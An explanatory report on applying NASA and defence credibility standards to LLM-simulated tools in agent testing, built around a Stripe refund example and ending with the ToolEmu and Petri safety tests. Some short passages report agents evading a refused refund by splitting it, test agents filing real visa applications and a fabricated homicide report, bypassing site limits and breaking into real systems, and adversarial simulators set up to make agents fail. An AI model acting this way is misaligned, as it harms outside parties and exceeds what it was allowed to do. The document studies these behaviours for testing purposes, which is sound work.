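# Can Engineering Credibility Standards Validate LLM-Simulated Tools for Testing AI Agents?

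## Testing agents with tools simulated by a language model

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their replies. The tools are ordinary software, such as a bank's refund function, an airline's booking system or a company calendar. Developers want to test an agent before it works with real customers, but if they test it on the real software, a mistake could issue a real refund. They can instead have a second large language model (LLM) write plausible imitations of the tool's replies without carrying out the agent's requests. This second model is called an LLM tool simulator.

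A test of this kind is only as good as the simulated tool's replies. Engineers who design spacecraft and weapons have the same problem with their simulations, and they have written standards for judging when to rely on a simulator. NASA (2024) publishes one, NASA-STD-7009B, to reduce the risk in decisions influenced by models and simulations. Whether standards like this can establish that an LLM tool simulator is fit for a stated use depends on what the simulator does. The example of a single refund shows most of what it does.

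### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer paid a shop $100 by card for four $25 items. One arrived broken, and the customer asks the shop's support agent for $25 back. The shop's developer has already given the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The shop takes payments through the payment company Stripe. Stripe's *Create a refund* documents the real refund tool's arguments, which include the identifier of the original charge and an optional amount in cents. If the agent omits the amount, it refunds the whole $100.

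1. The agent makes a tool call, a structured request to outside software. It has three parts, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists for the company's Claude models: an identifier that later matches the reply to the request, the name of the tool, and the input. Here the input holds the charge's identifier and the amount, 2500.
2. The shop's own program takes the arguments out of the request and sends them to Stripe. The language model runs nothing itself.
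3. Stripe checks the arguments. The charge must exist, and at least $25 of it must remain unrefunded.
4. The state changes. State is the stored data that a tool reads and alters: $75 of the charge now remains refundable, and the shop's balance is $25 lower.
5. Stripe replies with a record of the refund, including its identifier, amount, currency and a status, "succeeded". The program hands this text to the agent, which either calls another tool or tells the customer that the money is on its way.

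The loop repeats until the agent stops calling tools. If the customer comes back angry and demands the full $100, and the agent requests it, Stripe returns an error because only $75 is left. Errors strongly affect how an agent behaves. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, mistakes in the arguments should go back to the model as readable messages. The protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* explains that models can learn from the message and retry with corrected arguments. The agent's next step therefore depends on the last reply, and a wrong reply can lead the rest of the test through steps that would never have happened with the real tool.

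Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives only the tool's schema and the returned result, not its code. Anything that accepts the same request and returns text in the right format can therefore replace Stripe.

### What the simulator gets and what it must invent

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, built a typical simulator to measure how well agents do office work. For each tool call, their pipeline assembles a prompt from the tool's name, description and schema, the agent's arguments, and the earlier simulated replies. It checks that the agent has supplied the required arguments, has not made any up, and has used the right types. The language model then returns either an error or a response.

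When an agent calls a simulated Stripe refund tool, the simulator receives a description of the tool, a charge identifier and the number 2500. Stripe would look up the charge, but the simulator has no charge records, so it must invent whether the charge exists, how much the customer paid, whether the charge has already been refunded, and whether the shop has enough money for the refund. It can take some of these details from earlier calls. If the agent fetched the order two calls earlier and the simulator made up a total of $100, that figure is in the prompt and the next reply can agree with it.

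Much of the state that affects a refund never appears in the conversation. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a card refund that exceeds the shop's available balance becomes pending, while refunds to other payment methods fail. A refund can also fail later, for example if the customer has closed the account, and the money may take up to 30 days to return to the shop. A language model may have learned some of these rules in training, but the tool call doesn't contain the information needed to determine which of them applies at the time.

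Designers can give the simulator more information. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives it a record of the current state, so that a simulated flight-booking tool can report that a plane is full. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model summarize the task and update the summary after every call. A developer who has the real tool's source code can also include it in the prompt. These additions narrow the gap between simulated and real tools, but Zhang and colleagues warn that simulated output can still differ greatly from real output when a tool relies on an outside database, as airline reservation tools do.

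A false success is a simulated reply that reports success where the real tool would have returned an error, such as "succeeded" for the second refund, of $100. A false error is a simulated reply that reports an error where the real tool would have succeeded, such as a refusal of the valid $25 request.

### Canned replies, working copies and live systems

The easiest alternative is a canned reply. The developer writes one fixed answer for each tool, and the agent gets that answer whatever it requests. This takes minutes to set up and gives the same result on every run. Canned replies are a reasonable way to check that an agent fills in the arguments properly. But the $25 request and the $100 request both return "succeeded", and canned replies don't work for any task in which one step depends on the previous one.

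A working copy is real code with a real database, only small and private. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes one for a shop, with 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. The tools are Python functions, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect, and using a payment method missing from the user's profile always produces an error. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left, which is a cleaner check than any LLM tool simulator offers.

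Coded environments take work to build and need further work after release. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) records two years of repairs to a coded office environment. One search function returned at most five results, which made it impossible to find the person with the most tasks, and a formatting error caused every agent that copied an email faithfully to fail. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Japanese, reports that the original still contains invalid tasks despite revisions. Grading can be wrong even when the database is correct. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that made every expected change in τ-bench's successor and correctly told the user that the remaining flights cost $708. It failed because the answer key required $1,628, which included the flights the user had just cancelled.

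A working copy also simplifies the original tool. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose the simplest rules they could, so in their shop a customer can return or exchange a delivered order only once, whereas Stripe allows several partial refunds on one charge. Some vendors supply their own copy, which saves labour and is closer to the original. Stripe's *Sandboxes* describes test environments in which payments never reach the card networks, though they lack a few features, including one pricing plan. A sandbox is probably the best option for the refund example, but most tools don't have one.

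The remaining option is to test on the live system, where the replies are correct by definition but the agent's actions have real consequences. For example, Stripe keeps its processing fee when a shop refunds a payment, and only some card refunds can be canceled, for a short time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company's tests filed 20 visa applications on a US government website and sent a fabricated homicide report to authorities in Philadelphia. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Tests that are meant to be isolated can also reach live systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces one set of break-ins to a misunderstanding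 that left a test environment connected to the internet.

Live tools are also often unavailable or fail to return the data they describe. Somerstep and colleagues tried 1,520 servers from a public directory of tools for agents and could connect to 627 without buying access or obtaining special keys. They then called 8,233 tools, and about a third (2,763) returned real data of the kind described. This unreliability is the strongest practical argument for LLM tool simulators. A simulator needs only a tool's description, so a developer can simulate a thousand tools within hours, including ones that are broken, expensive or not yet written. However, the developer has to pay for a model's output at every call, may get a different reply to the same call the next day, and has no database to check when a reply looks odd.

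### Training, comparing, releasing

How much the odd replies matter depends on what the developer uses the simulated tools for. In training, the agent practises on them and a learning procedure adjusts it. Castellani and colleagues argue that such training lacks scale and variety, and they released 73,883 simulated tools to address this. A false success in training wastes an example or teaches a bad habit, but the developer can find out by testing the finished agent elsewhere. The models Castellani and colleagues trained improved on several benchmarks, some of which used real tools.

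Comparing agents requires more of the simulator. It can be wrong about Stripe without changing the ranking if its errors affect every agent equally, but they may not. A careful agent that looks up an order before refunding it makes more calls than a careless one, so it gets more bad replies and can score worse for being careful. Castellani and colleagues see hand-built copies and real interfaces as the natural choice for evaluation, which needs repeatable runs and known right answers.

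The third and most demanding use is deciding whether an agent is safe to release. The shop needs to know how often this agent will pay out money it should not, which a ranking can't show. The acceptable rate may be once in many thousands of conversations. Suppose the simulator gets 95% of its replies right and a task takes ten calls. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten replies are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About four in ten tasks then contain at least one reply that the real tool would not have given, and the shop has to detect the agent's rare failures despite these errors.

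Wrong replies from the simulator can also hide an agent's failures. Some agents may try to get around a refused refund, say by splitting it into smaller ones. A simulator prone to false successes rarely refuses anything, so the tester may never see this behavior. A false error can block a harmful payment that Stripe would have made, and a grader who counts only the money paid out will record no harm. Failures missed in testing can then affect customers after release.

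Even a mediocre simulator is useful for finding faults before release, because a person can read any exchange in which the agent seems to act badly and check it against Stripe's documented rules. A test with no bad actions is much harder to interpret, since the agent may be safe or the simulator may never have produced the situation in which it is unsafe.

### The engineers' terms

The standards start from a simulator's intended use, meaning the stated purpose and decision for which it is built and judged. NASA requires a written record of the intended use, including the decisions that the results will inform. "Testing the support agent" is too vague. "Deciding whether the agent may issue card refunds of up to $100 without a person's approval" is specific enough, and it implies that the simulator must get refusals right.

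Verification means checking that developers built the simulator as specified. If the specification requires an error whenever a refund exceeds the remaining charge, the developer sends a batch of excessive refund requests and counts the errors. Validation means checking how closely the simulator matches the real system for its intended use. If the simulator stands in for Stripe, the developer sends the same requests to both and compares the replies.

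A simulator can pass the first check and fail the second. Stripe's reference page for the refund tool describes two outcomes, a refund record or an error, but the rule about pending refunds is on a different page. A simulator that perfectly follows a specification written from the reference page alone would not include refunds that are pending because the shop has run out of money.

The referent is whatever the developer compares the simulator with. Recorded replies from the shop's own Stripe account would be a good one. NASA also accepts a similar system or a more faithful simulation, so Stripe's sandbox qualifies, though any differences between the sandbox and the live service carry over. The comparison covers only some inputs, and the simulator's domain of validation is the range over which it has been shown to match the referent. For example, agreement on a few hundred partial card refunds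 is not evidence that the simulator handles bank transfers correctly.

All this evidence is meant to establish a simulator's credibility. NASA defines credibility as the quality "to elicit belief or trust" in results. This definition fits language models poorly, because they write convincing refund records whether or not the charge exists. A safer definition is how far the evidence entitles a decision-maker to rely on the results. The last step is accreditation, in which an authority formally accepts a simulator for one specified use. DoD (2024), the US Defense Department's instruction, requires accreditation for the department's simulations and calls for the effort spent on checking to match the risk of the decision. If a shop accepts a simulator for training its agent, that acceptance therefore does not cover using the simulator to approve the agent's release.

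## How NASA grades a simulation, and whether its standard covers language models

NASA's standard grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch, and while the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. The piece of foam was hundreds of times larger than any in the model's test data. Columbia broke up on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. A 2004 report examined which of the accident board's findings applied to the whole agency, and NASA developed the standard in response. The first full version appeared in 2008, and the current one, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), is the second revision.

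NASA's standard contains 43 numbered requirements. Two require developers to test the simulation, one by verifying it and the other by validating it. Most of the rest require a written record of things like the simulation's assumptions, its known defects and the limits beyond which it stops working correctly. Nine cover the report to the person who makes the decision. The team must warn that person about every acceptance criterion the simulation missed and every assumption its users violated. It must also describe the uncertainty in the results or state clearly that it can't. A team may run a simulation outside its domain of validation, as the engineers did with Crater, but it must attach a warning that states which limit the team exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results.

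NASA prescribes what a team must do and leaves the methods to specialist guides, such as those for fluid dynamics and structural mechanics. A developer of an LLM tool simulator would probably have to devise their own methods.

### How much rigor a decision needs

The standard is optional unless a NASA program, project or contract cites it, though NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions. A team judges how critical a decision is by rating, on five-step scales, the consequence of getting it wrong and how much the simulation's results influence it. In the matrix below, "full" marks a clear candidate for following every requirement. "Discretionary" leaves the choice to project managers and the official to whom NASA has delegated technical authority. "None" means there is no pressing reason to apply the standard.

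| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling: the only evidence | None | Discretionary | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant: the main evidence, with some support | None | Discretionary | Discretionary | Full | Full |
| Moderate: balanced against other evidence | None | Discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary | Full |
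| Minor: limited support for other evidence | None | None | None | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| Negligible: minimal support for ample real-world data | None | None | None | None | Discretionary |

Suppose the shop from the refund example wants to let its agent refund up to $100 without approval, and its only evidence is a set of simulated tests, so the simulation's influence is controlling. If wrong refunds could push costs beyond the shop's normal margins without endangering the business, the consequence is moderate, and the decision calls for the full standard. The shop could instead let the agent handle some real refunds first, with an employee approving each one, which may well take less work than proving that the simulator is good. Once the shop has some data from the real system, the simulation's influence drops to minor, and the matrix no longer gives a reason to apply the standard.

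NASA offers the matrix as a representative method, and projects may adjust it. Projects also set the boundaries between levels of consequence. In NASA's example for cost, a loss above 5% of a program's budget is moderate, above 10% is significant, and above 15% is catastrophic.

### The eleven factors

Nobody can measure credibility directly, so NASA grades eleven factors that contribute to it, each from 0 to 4. Five concern the simulation's capability, which is NASA's term for how developers built it, and six concern the results of one use. Earlier versions of the standard combined the two groups in a single assessment. The split suits LLM tool simulators because researchers often publish a simulator that other people use. The researchers can grade the five capability factors once, but whoever tests an agent has to grade the other six for that test.

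Level 0 means "insufficient evidence" for every factor. A simulator that imitates Stripe perfectly gets a 0 for validation if nobody has documented its design or compared its replies with Stripe's. The first table lists the conditions for higher capability levels.

| Capability factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree (data used in development) | Some data traceable to informal documents; sources of all significant data known | Most data traceable to formal documents; processes for establishing significant data known; uncertainty in all data at least estimated | All data traceable to a sufficiently representative referent; all significant data acceptable in accuracy, precision and uncertainty | All data fully traceable to the real system and acceptable in accuracy, precision and uncertainty |
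| Verification | Informal checks, with some evidence of success | Documented checks of all components, features and couplings; most important errors within requirements | Rigorous checks of the end-to-end simulation; all important errors within requirements | Reliable checks of the end-to-end simulation; all errors within requirements |
| Validation | Correct design for a clearly stated intended use | Match with a representative system for at least some important outputs, at points within the operating domain | Match with the real system in a representative environment for all important outputs, at points that significantly span the domain | Match with the real system in its operating environment for all outputs, at points that completely span the domain |
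| Technical review of development | Favorable informal internal review of at least data pedigree, verification and validation | Favorable formal internal review of at least the same factors | Favorable independent review of all other capability factors | Favorable independent review in which the reviewers also grade the factors and reproduce the outcomes |
| Management of development | Informally documented roles and requirements; informal version control | Formally documented and approved roles and requirements; formal version control | Strict adherence to the process, with measured and documented compliance | Use of measurements and user feedback to improve process and product |

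The second table covers the use of the simulation. The simulation's domain of verification is the range of inputs for which the developers have found its solutions correct and accurate enough to meet the requirements.

| Results factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use assessment | Suitable purpose, assumptions and outputs; first use, or very different from earlier uses | Use within the simulation's limits; moderate differences from earlier uses | Use within the domain of verification; minor differences from earlier uses | Use within the domain of validation; nearly identical to earlier uses |
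| Input pedigree (data supplied for each run) | Some inputs traceable to informal documents; sources of all significant inputs known | Most inputs traceable to formal documents; processes for establishing significant inputs known; uncertainty in all inputs at least estimated | All inputs traceable to a sufficiently representative referent; all significant inputs acceptable | All inputs fully traceable to the real system and acceptable |
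| Uncertainty | Sources of input uncertainty identified and described in words | Most sources quantified and correctly classified; simplified estimate of their effect on outputs | Quantitative estimates for most outputs, taking in all known sources | Statistical analysis of all outputs, after rigorous and validated treatment of all known sources |
| Robustness (sensitivity of results to changes) | Estimate by analogy with similar problems | Measured for a few variables | Measured for many variables, including many of the most sensitive, and for some combinations | Measured for most variables, including most or all of the most sensitive, and for many combinations |
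| Technical review of use | Favorable informal internal review of at least input pedigree, uncertainty and robustness | Favorable formal internal review of at least the same factors | Favorable independent review of all other results factors | Favorable independent review in which the reviewers also grade the factors and reproduce the outcomes |
| Management of use | Informally documented roles and requirements; informal version control | Formally documented and approved roles and requirements; formal version control | Strict adherence to the process, with measured and documented compliance | Use of measurements and user feedback to improve process and product |

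These conditions come from the full definitions in the standard's Appendix E, which differ in places from the appendix's summary tables. For level 2 of data pedigree, the summary requires that developers can trace "some" of the data, while the full definition requires "most". The summary of level 3 for validation leaves out the condition about spanning the operating domain, so an assessor who used it alone could award a 3 to a simulator tested on only one narrow kind of request.

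Several terms in the tables need interpretation for a language model. At level 2 for uncertainty, the team must classify each source correctly. NASA separates inherent variation in the real system from uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge or from the simulation itself. If a language model simulating Stripe answers the same tool call differently on two runs, the difference counts as uncertainty from the simulation rather than inherent variation, because Stripe itself didn't vary. For robustness, the variables would include the wording of the tool's description and the version of the language model. NASA's guideline defines "few" as less than 20% of the variables, "many" as 20–50% and "most" as more than half, but there is no agreed list of the variables in a prompt from which to calculate these percentages.

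NASA also notes that teams who build simulations on general-purpose software sometimes neglect to examine the software itself. It requires evidence about both the software and the simulation built with it. In an LLM tool simulator, the language model is the general-purpose software, and the developer adds the prompt, tool schemas and surrounding program. Even a careful review of the prompt therefore leaves a large part of the simulator unexamined.

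### Validation in detail

Validation begins before anyone runs the simulation. In conceptual validation, the team checks that the intended use is clear and that the simulation's concept and specifications address it correctly. A refund simulator designed to track each charge but not the shop's available balance is inadequate for testing refunds, because Stripe's reply can depend on that balance. No simulation can score above 1 for validation until it passes this check, even if the team has run it on many examples.

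The team then compares the simulation's outputs with the referent. A set of inputs for which the two agree is a validation point, and the region that encloses these points is the domain of validation. This domain can differ between outputs. For example, a refund simulator might reproduce the status of card refunds well over a wide range of amounts but get the error messages right for only a few amounts.

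To judge whether a simulator agrees with its referent, NASA considers both the difference between their average results and the spread around each average. At a minimum, the two uncertainty intervals must overlap. If the simulator's average is *s* ± *u* and the referent's is *r* ± *v*, the intervals overlap when |*s* − *r*| ≤ *u* + *v*.

A developer can pass the minimum test more easily by testing less. For example, suppose Stripe returned errors for 8% of 500 recorded refund requests, and a simulator returns errors for 12% of 500. The usual 95% confidence intervals are about 5.6–10.4% for Stripe and 9.2–14.8% for the simulator. These overlap, so the simulator passes. With 5,000 requests each and the same error rates, the intervals shrink to about 7.2–8.8% and 11.1–12.9% and no longer overlap, so the simulator fails.

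This is why overlap can't be the whole test. NASA requires teams to record their acceptance criteria for validation, and the shop could, for instance, accept a difference of at most one percentage point. Even this would be too weak for testing agents, because two systems can refuse the same share of requests while refusing different ones, and the agent's next step depends on the particular reply. An LLM tool simulator needs a comparison of individual replies as well as averages.

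The referent also limits the grade. Level 2 allows a representative system, but level 3 requires the real system running in a representative environment. Stripe's sandbox could arguably be either, and an assessor would have to defend the choice. NASA allows a more faithful simulation as the referent at levels 2 to 4, but only if that simulation meets the conditions for the level. By the same reasoning, agreement with a second language model is weak evidence unless someone has validated that model against the real tool. Teams must also examine how they collected the referent data as rigorously as they validate the simulation.

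The last factor is how much of the operating domain the validation points cover. At level 2 they need only lie within it, at level 3 they must "significantly span" it, and at level 4 they must span it completely. NASA gives no percentage for "significantly". For refunds, the domain includes payment methods, currencies, account states and earlier calls. No test can cover every possible sequence of those calls, so a developer aiming for level 4 would have to define a very narrow use, such as a single full refund on a fresh card payment.

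### Why a simulator has no overall grade

NASA gives no partial credit for a level. A simulator that meets every condition for level 3 of verification except that one important error exceeds its limit gets a 2. NASA also tells assessors not to combine the factors, which it chose partly because they are largely independent. Averaging the eleven grades into a score such as "2.4 out of 4" would misuse the scheme. Excellent version control would raise the average, but it can't compensate for a failure to compare the simulator's replies with the real tool's.

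A project sets a threshold for each factor and reports the grade beside it, perhaps in a bar chart, so the decision-maker can see where the simulation falls short. NASA sets no minimum levels itself. It requires only that teams determine the levels and report them.

Compliance with NASA-STD-7009B is therefore weak evidence that a simulator matches the real system. A team that keeps every required record can validate its simulator against a referent that only loosely resembles the real system, report a grade of 2, and still comply. A buyer should ask for the grades, the thresholds and the intended use.

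### What it could mean to certify a simulator

Under NASA's standard, a team assesses its own simulation and reports the grades, and others decide whether to accept it. The program sets the acceptance criteria, the official with delegated technical authority approves them, and the decision-makers judge how much influence the results should have. The process does not end in a certificate. Other procedures end in a formal approval, but they differ in what they approve.

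The Department of Defense calls accreditation an "official certification". The record must identify the version of the simulation, its intended use, the criteria it had to meet and the authority that made the decision. The department's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008), better known as MIL-STD-3022, provides four templates for an accreditation plan, a plan and a report for the verification and validation work, and an accreditation report. The templates organize the evidence, but the authority still has to decide whether it is good enough.

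DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, requires a new accreditation for each new intended use, though developers can reuse earlier documents and focus on what has changed. Under this rule, a company that sells an LLM tool simulator couldn't have it accredited once for all customers, because each customer has a different agent, different tools and a different decision to make.

Flight simulators for training pilots come closer to having a certificate that belongs to the device. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*, in Part 60 of the aviation rules, covers any device that crews use to meet official training, evaluation or flight experience requirements. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls its approval "qualification". The Code's *FSTD objective data requirements* says the evidence must include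 the aircraft manufacturer's flight test data, plus relevant later data if the aircraft has changed in a way that matters for training. The FAA lists both objective tests and subjective requirements for full flight simulators, and it sets test tolerances for continuing qualification after the first approval.

To qualify a simulated refund tool in this way, a regulator would need recorded replies from Stripe's live service, and new recordings whenever Stripe changed its refund rules. It would also have to repeat the tests after every update to the language model. A lasting certificate depends heavily on a stable device and a manufacturer that supplies the data.

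NASA (2022), a set of software engineering requirements in force until March 2027, contains the closest parallel to testing an agent. Its rule SWE-070 covers the simulations that engineers use to qualify flight software. As in an agent test, the simulation helps determine whether other software is fit for service. Project managers must use simulations that have already been validated and accredited. An earlier version of the rule required each project to validate and accredit the simulations itself, according to the wording history in NASA's *SWE-070*.

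The same requirements leave accreditation of software development tools to the organization "best positioned" to judge. For an agent that issues refunds, this is probably the shop, which knows what decision is being made and has the Stripe records. NASA also requires projects to put simulations used in testing under version control before testing begins. A shop that rents a language model over the internet can do this only if the provider keeps the same version available.

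### Does the standard cover language models?

NASA's revised handbook for applying the standard, NASA-HDBK-7009B (NASA, 2026), adds guidance on AI models. Under this guidance, the standard should apply in most cases to an AI model intended to predict how a real system responds, whether the AI is the whole simulation or plays a significant role in producing its results. The standard may be less applicable to AI that does something else, such as generative chatbots, image generators and programs that transcribe meetings. For these, NASA recommends criteria from the AI field but doesn't name any in that passage. The handbook later describes generative AI tools as "outside of the scope of this Handbook".

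An LLM tool simulator is generative AI, often built on the same language model as a chatbot, so the remark, taken literally, excludes it. There are also substantive reasons to exclude it. NASA expects to evaluate AI models in much the same way as other statistical models, with known training data and a defined range of inputs and responses. A general-purpose language model is trained on a vast body of text, most of it unrelated to refunds, and its output is open-ended prose or code. Many of the handbook's recommendations are therefore hard to apply to it. An assessor who tried could produce a table of grades that looked sound, even though the methods behind it were designed for other kinds of models.

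But a language model that simulates a tool has to predict how a real system would respond, and NASA's standard covers AI models used for that purpose. NASA mentions chatbots as aids to simulation work, such as a program that takes notes for an engineer, and in that role they don't predict anything about the system under study. The remark about scope appears in a warning about confidential data and commercial tools, which NASA dates to 2024. It reads more like an aside than a considered decision about language models used as simulators.

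The standard's definitions are also broad. NASA defines a simulation as the imitation of a system's behavior, and it encourages applying the standard to uses beyond those listed. Even the requirement to record units of measurement applies here, because a simulator that reads a refund amount of 2500 as dollars instead of cents will give the agent a seriously wrong reply.

The functional reading is better. A wrong prediction exposes a decision-maker to the same risk whether it comes from an equation or a language model, and the handbook's own distinction depends on what the AI is for. The literal reading would also let a developer escape the standard by replacing a coded simulator with a generative one, which is usually harder to check.

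How well the methods fit depends on how developers built the simulator. NASA's handbook describes surrogate models, which learn the relationship between inputs and outputs from data and are then used in place of a slower simulation or new observations. When a surrogate based on machine learning informs a critical decision, NASA applies the same assessments to it as to any other simulation. A language model trained on recorded calls to a real tool is close to a surrogate model, but one given only the tool's name and schema is less so, because its replies aren't based on records of the tool's behavior.

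Some simulators stand in for tools that nobody has written yet. The handbook allows for this too, since the system a simulation represents can be real, proposed or imagined. Developers can check the design of such a simulator, which is enough for level 1 of validation. They can reach a higher level only if they find a similar tool or a validated simulation to compare it with.

Organizations outside NASA can use the handbook's eleven factors whether or not its legal scope covers language models. The harder problem is producing the evidence that the factors require.

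### What NASA asks of an AI model

NASA wants to know where the training data came from, what assumptions went into it, and what choices the developers made in building and training the model. It also wants tests on validation data that is independent of the training data. It calls the curation of data perhaps the most important part of the evidence and suggests that developers show four things:

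- They had enough training data to fit every parameter of the model with the confidence that the application needs.
- The data covered off-nominal circumstances, in which something goes wrong, as well as normal ones.
- They looked for coincidental patterns in the data that the model might have learned.
- They checked whether the data was "too clean", which would leave the model unable to cope with messy real inputs.

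Developers of an LLM tool simulator can't realistically show that they had enough data to fit every parameter, because the language model has billions of them and its makers didn't fit them to refund records. The standard's other points about data are more useful. For refunds, off-nominal circumstances include a charge that doesn't exist, a second refund that exceeds the remaining amount, and a shop without enough money in its account. False successes occur in these cases, and a test set made mostly of ordinary requests would contain few of them. Data can also be too clean if the developer takes examples only from documentation that mainly shows well-formed requests.

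Independent validation data is harder to find than it looks. Stripe's documentation is public, so a language model may have been trained on its example requests and replies, and a good score on them could reflect memorization. The shop's private records are a better choice, particularly if they date from after the model's training. They must also differ from any records the developer put in the prompt.

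Training data raises a more basic difficulty. NASA acknowledges that users often can't examine a commercial AI model or the data behind it. Even models described as open may have public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but private training data. NASA warns that this can make evaluation "difficult or impossible". Under the full definition of data pedigree, even a grade of 1 requires the sources of all significant data, so an unmodified commercial language model is unlikely to get any credit. The developer can document the schemas, examples and rules it added, but if the missing training data is significant, the no-partial-credit rule keeps the grade at 0.

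A developer could ask for the requirement to be changed. NASA calls this tailoring and allows it if the team gives its reasons and the proper authority approves. A shop might argue that it doesn't need to know how a language model learned about refunds if extensive tests against Stripe's live replies show that the model predicts them well. That argument would be reasonable for a narrow use, but the model's credibility would then depend entirely on validation, and the tests wouldn't support its replies to requests outside the tested range.

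### Precedents in medicine and in social simulation

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for computational models of medical devices, V&V 40, adapts several concepts from NASA-STD-7009, according to NASA. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on the credibility of AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs. Like NASA's matrix, the guidance considers both a model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Both documents are precedents for judging a model by its use, but neither is about language models that imitate software.

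*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also applied a general verification and validation framework to a simulation driven by language models. It simulated the market around AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Language models played organizations such as AI companies, investors and a regulator, while fixed rules determined scores, consumer behavior and most other consequences. In the simulation, keeping a benchmark's questions private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

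To test the simulation, they drew on a framework by Robert Sargent. NASA's standard includes an adapted version of his 1979 diagram of how a model relates to the real system. They asked separately whether the simulation was a reasonable setting for experiments and whether the particular finding held up. They also ran a version without language models, in which the organizations' decisions followed simple rules. They based their statistical claims on this version because they had too few runs with language models to support strong conclusions about how results were distributed.

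Dave and colleagues describe validating such simulations as an open problem, and they present theirs as a way to generate hypotheses for others to test. That use suits their evidence. Using a simulator to approve an agent for release is much harder to justify, because a shop needs the simulator to predict what Stripe will do.

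## ToolEmu and Petri: simulated tools in safety tests

Safety researchers took up simulated tools early because the actions they most want to observe could do harm on real systems, such as a real bank account. Ruan and colleagues pioneered the approach in 2023 with ToolEmu, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). In ToolEmu, GPT-4 simulates 311 tools across 144 test cases. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, in which a language model invents both the tools and their replies. Researchers use both systems to find unsafe behavior and to estimate how common it is, but the evidence supports the first use much better than the second.

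### How ToolEmu runs a test

Each ToolEmu test case starts from a harmless instruction that leaves out something important. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) ran these cases on 12 newer models. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access. The request is ambiguous, and an agent that guesses may give access to the wrong person. Other cases involve bank transfers, hospital records and traffic control.

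The agent calls tools in the usual loop while a language model writes the replies. The record of a run is a sequence

τ = (a₁, ω₁, a₂, ω₂, …, a_N, ω_N),

where each *a* is an action by the agent and each *ω* is the reply it received. An LLM judge, meaning a language model used to grade another model's output, then reads the user's instruction together with τ and scores how safe the agent was. It also scores how helpful the agent was. Bonagiri and colleagues report both scores on a scale from 0 to 3.

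Both the agent and the judge have to treat the simulated replies as facts. In the shop example, when the simulator falsely returns a success for the $100 refund, the agent carries on as if the customer had the money, and the judge counts a loss that could not have happened. The agent still made the request, so a person reading the transcript learns something from it even though the loss is fictional.

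An ordinary simulator may seldom produce a dangerous situation by chance, so ToolEmu has an adversarial version. This version also receives the test case's notes on what the instruction leaves out and which risky actions an agent might take, and it uses them to set up a state in which the agent is more likely to fail. In the delivery example, it could return two people called Alice Smith. *SafeAgent* (2025), a later system, also has both a standard and an adversarial simulator. When an agent opens a file called manuscript.txt, SafeAgent's adversarial simulator must fill the file with private content, such as confidential data, which is possible in a real manuscript but absent from most.

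### What human reviewers can confirm

Li and colleagues report that people reviewed failures flagged by ToolEmu and confirmed 68.8% of them as real-world risks. The other 31.2% of the reviewed flags were wrong. Li and colleagues call this a "false positive rate", which is misleading because that term means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of its tests.

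The difference is large. If both published figures applied to one agent over all 144 cases, the judge would flag about 34 runs, and reviewers would reject 10 or 11 of those flags. If the judge missed no real failures, the wrong flags would come from about 120 safe runs, a false positive rate of about 9%.

A flag can be wrong because the simulator produced an impossible reply or because the judge misclassified a reasonable action. The 68.8% figure reflects both kinds of error. A developer who wants to improve the system needs to measure them separately, because a better judge won't stop the simulator from making up bank rules.

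Reviewers who ask whether a failure could really happen are judging plausibility. A stricter test is whether the real tool would have given the same reply. Suppose the shop has only $10 available and the agent requests a $25 card refund. The simulator reports that the refund failed for lack of funds, and most reviewers would find that plausible, but Stripe would have marked the refund as pending. Because of this false error, the tester never sees how the agent handles a pending refund, for instance whether it tells the customer that the money has already been sent.

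On NASA's validation scale, plausibility judgments can support level 1 at most, because every higher level requires a comparison with a referent. Adding reviewers would make the judgments more reliable but would not provide a referent.

A simulator whose stated use is to find failures can reach level 2 with fairly little work. Its important output is the flagged failure, so a tester can take a sample of flagged runs, send the same tool calls to a sandbox or working copy, and record how many of the failures recur.

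### Finding failures and counting them

When Anthropic launched Petri, it defended imperfect safety tests, calling the overall evaluation "very provisional and extremely valuable" and arguing that each case of concerning behavior is informative regardless of the value of the summary scores. The argument applies to ToolEmu too, since a tester loses only some reading time on a wrong flag. If about two in three flags are correct, that is a good result for a test that Li and colleagues say takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours using a real sandbox.

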